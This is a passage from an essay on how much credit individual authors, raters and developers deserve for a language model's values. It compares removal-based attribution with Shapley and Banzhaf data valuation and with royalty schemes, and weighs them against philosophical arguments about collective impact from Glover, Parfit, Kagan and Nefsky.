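Far fewer people take part in post-training than wrote the pretraining text, so each of them probably has much more influence on a model's values. OpenAI reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors had written and ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies now use larger workforces, and models write or grade many of the examples, but the workers are still very few compared with the people who have written something on the internet. Only a few people write a guiding document such as Anthropic's constitution.

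Suppose a model were shaped by 10 million authors, 1,000 raters and 10 people writing its guiding document, and each group had the same total influence. An average rater would have 10,000 times as much influence as an average author, and an average writer of the document a million times as much. Now suppose the authors, through pretraining, had 99% of the influence and the other two groups had half a percent each. A rater would still have about 50 times an author's influence, and a writer of the document about 5,000 times. These numbers are invented, but with almost any plausible numbers, a member of either smaller group would have more influence than an author.

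The calculation assumes that influence can be divided into separate shares. If post-training selects among tendencies that came from pretraining, the result depends on both stages, and neither the writers nor the developers could have produced it alone.

The objection also averages over people with very different roles. The writers of a guiding document have influence because a company uses their text to produce and judge thousands of training answers, not because of the words alone. Lu and colleagues ended the pretraining of one model copy on writing about how AI should behave, including text from OpenAI's Model Spec, but this ordinary pretraining did not consistently protect against the loss of refusals. An engineer who writes nothing can also have a large effect by choosing to train on WildChat instead of Alpaca, or on programming examples instead of helpfulness examples.

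Influence can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues used models with a political lean to produce training material for smaller models, and the lean carried over even though the material contained no explicit questions of opinion. The people who wrote or rated answers for an older model may therefore affect the values of a newer one.

A single rater may still make very little difference. If she judged 500 pairs in a dataset of 270,000, the size Tice and colleagues used, she supplied less than 0.2% of the judgments. Bhatia and colleagues found that even whole standard datasets of this kind barely change a model's values. Leaving out her judgments would probably have no detectable effect, although a company hired her specifically to help decide how the model should behave.

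## Dividing credit for a jointly made model

A rater has helped decide how a model behaves even if removing that rater's judgments would make no noticeable difference. This counts against the objection's second premise, which equates a work's contribution with its removal difference. The premise is plausible when people contribute separately. If three neighbours put money in a jar, taking out one neighbour's money leaves exactly that much less. The premise works badly when contributions overlap or depend on each other, as texts in a training set do.

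### Three authors

Suppose a model's advice about frail parents depends on the work of three authors. A and B each wrote a memoir arguing that an old man should be free to take risks in his own house. The model can learn this view from either memoir, and training on both adds nothing more. On some agreed scale, learning the view is worth 6. C's work on the exhaustion of carers adds 3, so the three works together are worth 9.

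Without A's memoir the model is still worth 9, because it still has B's, so A's removal difference is 0. B's is also 0, and C's is 3. These differences add up to 3, so nobody gets credit for the other 6 points, even though the model would lose 6 points without both memoirs.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Each author's credit is the value she adds when she joins those before her, averaged over every order in which the authors could join.

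| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

A and B each get the 6 points in half of the orders, so their Shapley values are 3 each. C's is also 3, and the total is 9.

Removal can also credit authors with too much. Suppose the model gives useful advice, worth 9, only if it has trained on all three works, and is worth nothing otherwise. Removing any one work destroys all the value, so each author's removal difference is 9 and the three differences add up to 27. Under Shapley's rule, only the last author to join adds any value. Each author is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 3.

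An objector could correctly reply that nothing would be different without A's memoir, though philosophers disagree about whether a redundant cause still counts as a cause. But the objection uses removal to decide how much credit each author deserves. Used that way, removal leaves out most of the value in the first case, where A gets no credit, and counts it three times in the second, where the objector would have to credit each author with all of it.

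### The formula and its axioms

For *n* authors, let *v*(*S*) be the value of a model trained only on the works of a group *S*. Author *i*'s Shapley value is

φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/*n*) × the sum, for *k* = 0 to *n* − 1, of the average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] over all groups *S* of *k* other authors

In the overlapping case, A adds 6 when nobody else is present. She adds 0 when only B is present and 6 when only C is present, an average of 3. She adds 0 when both are present. The average of 6, 3 and 0 is 3, as in the table.

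Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. One is that an author who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. People don't always follow this condition, though it seems obvious. A football club, for example, may give a medal to a reserve goalkeeper who never left the bench. By the same reasoning, an author might deserve some recognition because a company chose and used her book, even if the book turned out to add nothing.

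Another axiom is that two authors who add the same amount to every group get the same credit. The rule therefore ignores effort, originality and who came first. If A spent ten years on her memoir and B paraphrased it in a weekend, they still get 3 each.

Under the linearity axiom, when a model's value is the sum of several scores, an author's credit for the total must be the sum of her credits for each score. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) defend this in *What is your data worth?* by arguing that a model's test result is usually a sum over individual test questions. But the axiom lets good and bad effects cancel. A novelist who improves a model's storytelling score by 5 points and lowers its safety advice score by 5 gets no credit for the total, although she has changed the model in two ways.

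The efficiency axiom, the most disputed of the four, requires the credits to add up to the value of the whole. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, report the argument that machine learning does not need it, because a model's score is seldom an amount of money and many uses of data values require only a ranking. A moral objection is that credit may not be a fixed quantity to be divided. Two parents who raise a child well, for example, do not each deserve exactly half the praise.

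Ghorbani and Zou state the first three axioms, reject removal for failing them, and conclude that only Shapley's rule meets them. That is a mistake, because removal meets all three. The axiom it fails is efficiency, since removal differences need not add up to the total. Wang and Jia place both rules in a larger family, the semivalues, which all satisfy the other axioms, though most of them fail efficiency. An objector can therefore keep the second premise by rejecting efficiency, but she then has to give up the idea that a removal difference is the author's share of anything, so a difference of zero no longer shows that the author's share is zero.

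### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley's rule to training data and called the result Data Shapley. An exact calculation needs a model for every group of contributors, and 30 contributors form more than a billion groups. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders of contributors and retrained the model as each one joined. Once further data barely changed the model's score, they stopped and counted everyone later in that order as adding zero.

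In one experiment, they predicted cancer diagnoses from the records of 1,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health database. The predictions quickly got worse when they removed the records with the highest Shapley values first, and improved when they removed those with the lowest values first. In a separate test of finding mislabelled examples, Data Shapley did well with all three models they tried. Removal differences did reasonably well with one model and little better than chance with the other two.

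A contributor's value can also be negative. When Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the value of Nottingham's data was clearly below zero. Age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but in the Nottingham data the people with cancer were not significantly older than the others. Nobody in Nottingham had done anything wrong; their data did not fit the pattern found elsewhere. The researchers stress that a value holds only for a particular learning method, measure of performance and set of other data.

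Wang and Jia found that such values can be very unstable. They valued images from a standard collection five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average correlation between runs was 0.001 for rankings by removal difference and 0.038 for rankings by Shapley value, both close to what chance would produce. An author could rank near the top in one calculation and near the bottom in the next, with the same data and method.

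Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, a rule that political scientists use to measure voting power. It averages how much a contributor adds to each possible group of the others, weighting every group equally. Since there are far more middle-sized groups than very small or very large ones, the middle-sized groups largely determine the result. Wang and Jia proved that, of all the semivalues, this rule tolerates the most noise before two contributors who clearly differ can change places in the ranking.

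The drawback of this stability is that the Banzhaf values may not add up to the full 9. In the overlapping case they do, because they are 3, 3 and 3, the same as the Shapley values. But when all three works are necessary, each author adds 9 to only one of the four possible groups of the others, so each gets 2.25. That totals 6.75 and leaves 2.25 unassigned.

### Credit within one training run

Retraining a large language model for many different groups of texts is out of the question. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a way to calculate credit while a model trains. At each adjustment of the parameters, they estimate how much every text in the batch lowers the loss on a chosen test passage:

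credit of a text ≈ step size × (gradient of the text · gradient of the test passage)

The gradients are the same lists of slopes that influence functions use. A text earns credit when training on it moves the model's parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the test passage. A text's total is the sum of its credits over the whole training run, and the totals of all texts add up to roughly the fall in that loss. A more exact version also accounts for overlap between texts in the same batch, so near-copies share the credit.

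This differs from the calculation for the three authors, because it uses the order in which the texts were used in training instead of averaging over all orders. If A's memoir came early and B's much later, the model would have learned their shared view before training reached B's, and A would get most of the 6 points. If the texts had been shuffled differently, B could have got them. Wang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method describes one particular model. An author whose claim depended on the result might reasonably object that her credit was partly luck.

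They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design, which they trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted material removed. The simpler version of the method added almost nothing to the training time, and the more exact one roughly doubled it. About 16% of the texts had negative values, meaning that they made the model worse at predicting the test text, even though the collection's makers had already filtered it for quality. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps.

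Credit also depended on the stage of training. For a passage of mathematics, general web pages helped at the very beginning, then briefly did harm, and finally made almost no difference. Scientific papers received a much larger share of the credit than their share of the text.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a text gets credit for output that does not copy it. They took a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians and had another model write several versions of it, from close paraphrases to a new story about a violinist who discovers jazz. They ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to predicting each version. The original passage came first for the close paraphrases and about 32nd for a heavy rewrite. For the new stories on a similar topic, it still ranked about 142nd to 146th on average. An influence function ranked it 292nd, and a search for matching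 words ranked it below 20,000th.

The researchers conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The ranking supports this conclusion insofar as it shows influence beyond copying. But more than 140 other texts contributed more to the story about the violinist, and even a highly ranked text may have only a tiny share.

### The share of one novel

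A rough calculation for a commercial model shows how much Shapley's rule changes the objection. Before training, a model that chooses at random among 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5. Training on 15 trillion tokens might lower this to about 2, a fall of 9.5. If all text were equally useful, Shapley's rule would credit a novel of 120,000 tokens with 8 billionths of that fall, or about 0.00000008. This is nearly 500 times the rise in loss that scaling laws predict from removing the novel.

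The training set contains the equivalent of 125 million such novels. Their removal differences would add up to only about 0.02, so removal leaves more than 99% of the fall in loss unassigned. The overlap between A's and B's memoirs is therefore typical of a large training set. Nearly all the value comes from things the model could have learned from many different texts, and nobody gets credit for those things under removal.

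The objector can still say that a share of 8 billionths is negligible, though she can no longer say that the novelist contributed nothing or that all the authors' contributions would add up to almost nothing. Whether she is right may depend on what the share is for. Eight billionths of a trillion dollars is $8,000, more than the roughly $3,000 per title in the Anthropic settlement, so a share this small could be worth having as money. It is much less clear that it would be worth anything as a say over the model's values.

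More training text still reduces an author's credit, but less steeply than it reduces the removal difference. As the training text grows from 10 billion to 15 trillion tokens, the novel's share of the credit shrinks by a factor of 1,500, while its removal difference shrinks by a factor of about 12,000.

The objector can also reasonably challenge how Shapley's rule reaches its figure. By the same scaling law, about 98% of the fall in loss comes from the first 1% of the text. So about 98% of the novel's credit comes from imagined orders in which it falls within that first 1%, when the model knows very little and almost any competent prose would help. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that Shapley's rule gives a lot of weight to small groups of data, although a language model trained on so little may produce nothing meaningful. The novelist would get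 most of her credit for improving models that no company would release, and hardly any for her effect on the model that people use.

### What counts as value

Loss is easy to measure, but judging an author's claim to a say over a model's values seems to require measuring those values, such as by counting how often the model tells the daughter of the man with dementia to let him stay at home.

The measure depends on which values count as higher. A and B earn positive credit for their memoirs if higher means more respect for the father's independence, but may earn negative credit if it means more concern for his safety. People would have to agree on which values are good before they could work out who deserves a part in choosing them, so the calculation is circular as a basis for a say. Crediting authors for the size of a change regardless of its direction would avoid this, but then a propagandist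 who made a model crueller would earn as much credit as someone who made it kinder by the same amount.

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) suggests that the buyer and the contributors could agree in advance on a measure, such as one that scores unfair models lower. That could work for a contract between a few parties. But millions of authors disagree about old age, religion and politics, so agreeing on the measure would already be a large part of deciding what the model should value.

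The result also depends on which texts the calculation assumes every model has trained on. If these include all public-domain writing, and a Victorian essayist had already made A and B's argument, their memoirs add nothing and they get no credit.

### Engineers and computing power

Making a chatbot from books also takes work by the people who build it. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, note that Data Shapley implicitly gives the training data all the credit for a model's performance, because the values it assigns to the data add up to the whole of that performance. They propose counting the designer of the learning method as another player.

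Suppose a developer joins the three authors in the overlapping case, and nobody can make a model without her. She adds nothing if she joins first, because there are no works to train on, and all 9 points if she joins last. Averaging over every order gives her 5.5 points, C 1.5, and A and B 1 each. Adding the developer reduces every author's credit and puts C, who was level with A and B, ahead of them. A and B lose more than C because each of them earns credit only by joining after the developer and before the other.

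*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* reports the same pattern in an experiment on classifying pictures of dogs and fish. The party that did the computing received the largest share, which grew as more people contributed data, while the average contributor's share shrank.

With loss as the measure and the scaling law used above, an indispensable developer of a commercial model would get about 99.7% of the credit if the calculation treated the authors as millions of individuals, who would share the remaining 0.3%. But if the authors acted as a single body, neither side could produce anything without the other, and each would get half.

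The split also depends on whether the developer is indispensable. Yona and colleagues credit a designer only with what her method adds beyond an existing one. If a standard method would have produced an equally good model from the same works, she gets nothing and the authors divide all 9 points. Anyone who argues that staff writers could have replaced novelists like Bartz should also accept that other companies could have replaced Anthropic.

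Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, divide the credit for an AI-generated image among still more players: the training pictures, the base model, the person who fine-tuned it and the prompt. They also reduce the credit of weak contributors in small groups, and chose the strength of this penalty by comparing the results with people's judgments. That is a sensible way to build a payment system, but it means they corrected the formula to match people's sense of fairness.

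### A royalty for each output

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed using Shapley values to pay copyright owners. For each picture or text that a model generates, they define the value of a group of owners as

*v*(*S*) = ln [*p*<sub>S</sub>(output) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(output)]

Here *p*<sub>S</sub> is the probability that a model trained on the group's works would produce the same output, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability for a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain material. An owner's royalty share is her Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values counted as zero. If a user pays a dollar and an owner's share is 0.3, the owner gets 30 cents, minus her part of whatever the developer keeps.

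The researchers reject removal as a way to divide credit because it would pay neither of two owners whose nearly identical works the model needed, as A and B illustrate.

Researchers tested the scheme for dividing credit on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. When a model imitated one of these artists, that artist generally received the largest share. In a test with five collections of text, medical abstracts earned the most credit for a medical abstract, while the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which were in other languages, had a negative value.

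A test with company logos was less reassuring. Wang and colleagues asked a model trained on the logos of Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone for a Coca-Cola logo, and the four companies received nearly equal royalties. The researchers take this as a sign that the scheme does not favour anyone unfairly. But because the scheme divides each company's value by the total, it pays out the whole royalty even when none of them contributed much. The researchers acknowledge that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once the values become ratios.

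These tests involved only four or five owners. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, and write that the shares of very small sources would be "minimal and potentially noisy". Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, considers Data Shapley practical only for dividing revenue among a few major providers, and adds that people have not agreed on a fair measure of influence. A novelist would probably have to take part through a publisher, a union or another large group.

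### Shell companies and copies

Once authors belong to groups, owners can gain by changing the groups. Suppose a publisher owns two books and a novelist owns one. Any one book makes a model worth 6 points, any two make it worth 8, and all three make it worth 9. If the publisher counts as one player, it adds 8 when it joins first and 3 when it joins second, which averages to 5.5 and leaves 3.5 for the novelist. If the publisher puts each book in a separate company, there are three equal players, and each gets 3. The publisher's companies now have 6 points between them, and the novelist has lost half a point, even though the books are the same.

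Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They proved that a group raises its expected total credit by splitting whenever each addition of data helps less than the last and that decline slows down, a pattern common in machine learning. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) had examined a similar trick, in which a player divides its votes among several false identities.

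To test the attack on the royalty scheme, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands. They then split Google's logos into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Although the pictures were unchanged, Google and Sprite each received a larger total share than Vodafone when the generator produced a Vodafone logo.

Grouping can change the result even when nobody is cheating. The researchers also measured how much medical records from 442 people helped predict the progress of diabetes, grouping the records in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. Depending on the grouping, the young, the middle-aged or the old appeared to have contributed most.

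To fix this, they add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's credit not depend on how anyone else's data is grouped. They proved that only one rule satisfies all five axioms: a group's credit is the sum of the Shapley values of its individual items of data. In the publishing example, the publisher gets 6 and the novelist 3 however many companies there are. In the diabetes test, the young received the most credit under every grouping.

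The repair works only if people first agree on what counts as one item. Treating a novel as one item could give a different result from treating it as 30 chapters, for the same reason that splitting the publisher's books did. A uniform unit, such as a 512-token passage, would prevent authors from manipulating the count, but it would also count a long book as many contributors and a short poem as one.

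Copying is harder to prevent. If A publishes her memoir again under a false name, the 6 points are split among three interchangeable memoirs. A collects 4 for her two copies, and B's credit falls from 3 to 2. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that when returns diminish and a duplicate adds nothing new, an owner who copies her own data once never loses credit under Shapley's rule and may gain some.

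Under the Banzhaf rule, A's two copies still earn 3 points in total, so she gains nothing. But B's credit drops to 1.5, because she now adds something only when both of A's copies are absent. Measuring credit by removal discourages copying more severely. If a pirate republishes C's essay and the calculation treats the pirate as a separate contributor, C's removal difference falls from 3 to 0, and she loses all her credit.

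Lee and colleagues say that defending against copying in general, while also preventing the shell company attack, remains an open problem. They suggest deleting duplicates before calculating credit. That would catch a pirate who reprints C's essay, but not one who rewrites it thoroughly. Stricter software might catch the rewriter too, but it might also treat B as a copyist because she independently reached the same view as A.

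## Whether a part too small to notice still counts

The formulas for dividing credit can give an author a share even when the model would be the same without her work. Whether she deserves that share is a moral question. Philosophers have argued over similar questions since the 1970s, mostly using cases in which many people together do harm. These cases test the objection's second premise, that a work's contribution is the difference that removing it would make to the model. That difference can be close to zero because the work's effect is spread thinly over many people, or because other works would have had the same effect. Both reasons apply to a typical novel, but they raise different problems.

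### Small effects on many people

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. On the first raid, every bandit eats one plateful. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

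Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, which is one lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, he applied it to harms that build up gradually. An election instead has a sharp threshold, and votes beyond the one that secures victory change nothing.

The bandit case undermines the habit of calling a difference negligible because no single person notices it. It does not refute the second premise, because the difference one bandit's absence would have made is exactly his share. If he had stayed at home, every villager would have kept one bean, or a hundred beans in all.

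In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) made the same point with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he counted it as a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people.

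A novel's effect on a chatbot is spread out in a similar way. Suppose that leaving out *The Lost Night* would change the chatbot's recommendation in 2 of every 10 billion answers, a figure borrowed from the novel's estimated effect on average loss. If the chatbot gave a billion answers a day, the novel would change about one answer every five days. If ten million answers a year were about frail parents, the novel would change one of those about every 500 years.

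These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Parfit's reasoning supports a novelist's claim to a say. Her effect is real and larger than it looks from any one conversation. But the torturers' case is striking partly because there are as many victims as torturers, so each torturer's tiny effects add up to one person's agony. A novelist's effects add up to something comparable only if the chatbot gives enough answers to make up for the size of its training set, and it may not give that many on the questions over which people most want a say.

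### The chance of tipping the balance

Parfit believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, found that hard to accept and looked for acts that make a large difference instead. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but every 25th leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to be raised and killed:

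expected effect = (1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

So the customer should treat the purchase as though it cost one chicken its life, even though it probably changed nothing.

Other cases seem to have no such tipping point. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart bound for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to feel. Andrea Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, reports that Kagan and others think there must be a tipping point even here, because if no extra drop could ever relieve a man's thirst, no number of drops could. Asker adds that other philosophers, including Julia Nefsky, are not convinced.

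Chatbots do have tipping points. They usually pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a tiny change in a probability will occasionally change the word. A novelist could therefore say that her book had some chance of changing an answer that mattered.

But Kagan's argument supports the novelist's claim less strongly than it supports the case against buying chicken. In his example, every 25 purchases lead to 25 more chickens, so each customer's expected effect is an equal share of the total. A novel's expected effect is only about a five-hundredth of an equal share, because each text adds less as the training set grows. Kagan himself rejects equal shares, arguing that belonging to a group that causes harm does not mean that one's own act has caused any.

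The expected effect could be even smaller. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2018) disputes the reasoning that Kagan and others use. According to Asker, Budolfson argues that, because of how supply chains work, the chance of one purchase affecting production may be so small that the pleasure of the meal outweighs the expected harm. AI companies can also absorb small changes. Anthropic's engineers chose from millions of volumes, and one fewer would seldom have changed their plans.

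Kagan's calculation is also meant for someone who is still deciding what to do. The creators' claim concerns a model that already exists, so a given book has either tipped some outcome or it hasn't. If it hasn't, the fact that it might have seems a weak basis for a claim.

### When something else would have had the same effect

Parfit also described two people, X and Y, who shoot him at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him. Each shot has a removal difference of zero, so by the second premise neither contributed anything to his death. That is absurd, so the premise cannot be true of contributions in general. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Likewise, an act can be worth doing because it is one of a set that together helps people. The two memoirs in the three-author example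 overlap as the shots do, since the model could learn the same view from either.

Removal is a better guide when someone is choosing what to do. Suppose five people go to rescue a hundred miners when four would be enough. If each rescuer counts an equal share, each saves 20 lives, so someone who could save ten other people elsewhere should join the rescue instead, and those ten would die needlessly. Parfit concluded that the fifth rescuer should compare what would happen with and without her, which is what a removal difference measures. An objector can therefore defend removal as a measure of what one act changes, but the two shots show that someone can share responsibility for a result without changing it.

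Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and by that test, neither X nor Y caused the harm. For such cases, legal scholars have the NESS test, named by Richard Wright, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls this a widely shared intuition about causes. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) report that most scholars regard Wright's account as an improvement on the classic one by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

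Under the test, X's shot is a cause of the death. The conditions present other than Y's shot, such as the loaded gun, X's aim and X's shot, are together enough to cause the death, but without X's shot they are not. The same reasoning makes Y's shot a cause too.

Suppose a company trains a model on a million novels, any 1,000 of which would be enough to teach it tact. *The Lost Night* and 999 others would therefore be enough, but those 999 alone would not. This makes Bartz's novel a cause of the model's tact, even though the model would be just as tactful without it. This is the best result for novelists so far, but it holds equally for the other 999,999 novels. The test also doesn't measure how much each novel mattered. The Banzhaf value, by contrast, depends on how many groups of novels would be enough only if the novel were added, and very few of the possible groups contain exactly 999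 other novels.

The result also depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. Every text, even a tax form, may be necessary for the exact values of a model's parameters, but nobody has reason to care about those. A creator using the NESS test has to name an outcome that matters, such as the model's tact, and show that her work could have helped to produce it.

Parfit later withdrew his appeal to sets of acts. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. If X and Y each shot without knowing about the other, each had good reason to think that he would kill, which is enough to blame him. Parfit also thought that appealing to a group still depends on single acts, because we have to work out whose acts had some real effect before we can say who belongs to the group. Where the average effect of an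 act differs from the effect of one more such act, he preferred to count the effect of one more. For a novel, the two differ about 500-fold, so his preference supports the objector.

However, one remark in the draft helps creators. Parfit denied that blame is a fixed quantity to be divided, since two people who commit a murder together do not each deserve half the blame that one would deserve for committing it alone. If credit works the same way, a million novelists who together taught a model tact might each deserve more than a millionth of the credit.

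### Helping without making a difference

In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky discusses a voter who knows that her one vote for Hillary Clinton will not decide the election but still sees it as real progress towards a win. Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right, because an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference.

According to Asker, an act can help in Nefsky's sense if, when the person acts, the result might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way, and might happen at least partly because enough people do. Asker illustrates the limits of this with passengers bailing out a flooding ship with buckets. If automatic pumps are certain to save the ship at the last moment, the passengers may still cause its rescue by emptying it first, but they have not helped, because the ship was never going to sink.

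Whether a novelist could have helped depends largely on when one asks. While a company was still deciding whether to use books at all, it may have been uncertain whether the model would learn to write with tact, and a novel could have helped. The staff writers Anthropic could have hired instead would be like the pumps only if the company was certain to hire them. Once the company had committed to millions of books, one more could hardly have helped in this sense. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes a version of the water case in which Bill Gates has a machine that will fill the cart however many people contribute, and adding the last of several million novels is much like pouring a pint into that cart.

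Nefsky also denies that adding to a total is enough to give someone a moral reason to contribute. Two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter still buys only three. Nefsky attributes to Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren the view that the third person has a moral reason to put in the quarter because doing so would make her a participant. Nefsky finds this implausible, since the quarter cannot help anyone. The NESS test supports her, because no combination of the money buys more bars with the quarter than without it. By the same reasoning, a company's use of a novel in training does not prove that the novel helped to shape the model's values.

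Asker objects that Nefsky's account fails the standards Nefsky sets for other people's accounts, including that the reason to act should be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. A similar problem arises for authors, because Nefsky's two conditions do not measure how much an act helps. A novelist with 20 books and someone who wrote one forum post might both have helped, and the account gives no way to rank them.

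### From helping to a right to decide

These philosophers' arguments concern what people have reason to do and what others can blame them for. A woman who pours her pint into the water cart has done what she ought to do, but that doesn't give her a vote on where the cart goes. The creators are claiming an entitlement to power over the result, which none of these philosophers was trying to show that small contributors should have.

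Most of the people in these examples also chose to act, knowing roughly what they were doing. Parfit's principles for the water carriers and the torturers apply only if each person knows the facts and believes that enough others will act the same way. Bartz made no such choice, because an engineer at Anthropic put her novel into the training data. The engineer resembles the person pouring the water more than Bartz does.

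Authors who didn't consent have a different complaint, but it supports payment or withdrawal more directly than a say over the model's values. If someone steals a pint of water from a woman's kitchen to pour into the cart, her complaint is just as strong if the thief spills it on the way. Like the Anthropic settlement, her complaint doesn't depend on what she contributed.

But people can have a right to part of something without having chosen to contribute to it. If a warehouse mixes two farmers' grain without asking, it would be fair for each farmer to own a share of the heap. The comparison is imperfect, because the farmers had owned all the grain and can no longer get their own back, whereas an author still has her book. Still, it suggests that not having chosen to contribute does not by itself rule out her claim.

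Nefsky distinguishes the question of why to act when a result is still open from the question of why it matters to be a cause of something that would have happened anyway. Her example of the second is the philosopher Bernard Williams's fictional chemist George, who is offered a job developing weapons that someone else will develop if he refuses. The creators' claim is closer to the second question because it concerns a model that is already finished. But Nefsky's account of helping addresses the first, and she warns that an answer to one may not answer the other.

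To claim a say on the basis of these arguments, creators need a further premise. One possible premise is that people whose works together gave a model its values are entitled to help decide those values, even if they never chose to contribute and removing any one person's work would barely change the model. This assumes both that the group has earned a say and that its members inherit it. Kagan raises a similar difficulty about duties, writing that even if a group has a duty to stop polluting, it is unclear whether each member has inherited that duty.

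The premise would also need a limit, because a novelist's writing teachers and the authors she learned from helped to make her novels and so indirectly helped to make the model. The philosophical cases show that nobody can dismiss the premise merely by pointing out that the model would be the same without her, but they don't establish the premise or supply the limit.

### Which group an author belongs to

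If an author's claim rests on what a group did, someone has to define the group. Meta's engineers tested whole collections of books, and Judge Chhabria considered all copyrighted books together, but neither was trying to identify who should share a say in the model's values.

Parfit's first answer was to choose the smallest group whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. Without that rule, he pointed out, one could add Fred Astaire to any pair of murderers, since the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, Björn Petersson draws on Parfit's cases to argue that an act belongs to the relevant set because of its causal relation to a particular harm.

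These rules exclude irrelevant people but do not single out one group of authors. Suppose again that any 1,000 of a million novels would teach a model tact. To prevent the model from learning it, a company would have to leave out at least 999,001 of them. It could choose that many in an astronomical number of ways, and any given novel, including *The Lost Night*, would be left out in 99.9% of them. Almost any work belongs to some influential set, so belonging to one cannot by itself distinguish one author's claim from another's.

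Nicholas Vincent, the computer scientist who questioned Zuckerberg's remark, argues in his newsletter, Data Leverage, that the figure of 0.06% for one book matters only if every author would bargain alone in a market for training data. He considers it just as unrealistic to credit the world's creators with all of a model's performance, which assumes that they would all cooperate perfectly. He would measure the value of data for economic sectors, firms, groups of firms and perhaps some interest groups, but probably not for individual people or books. He thinks no technical method can settle the right size of group, which for a market or a lawsuit depends on how well the people who made the data can coordinate.

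In *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value to AI?* (2024), Vincent accepts that removing an average creator's work would have almost no effect on the benchmarks Meta cares about, and that a payment based on that effect would probably be small. But he points out that wages in many fields depend on collective bargaining as well as individual merit. If everyone withdrew their work, AI development would nearly stop, though he would not want that to happen. He also thinks organising could be easier online than elsewhere, because joining a group might take one click.

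Once someone has chosen a group of training examples, researchers can estimate its effect on the model. Influence functions work best for single examples. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether these functions remain useful when many examples are removed at once. The usual formula adds up the influence of each example in the group. The researchers built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They formed the groups in seven ways, such as by shared features, by category or at random. Then they retrained the models without each group and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones.

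The predicted order of the groups closely matched the real one, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions usually understated how much a group mattered. Duplicates can cause this, because removing one has little effect while the others remain. Adding up small individual effects would therefore tend to undervalue a group of authors whose works overlap.

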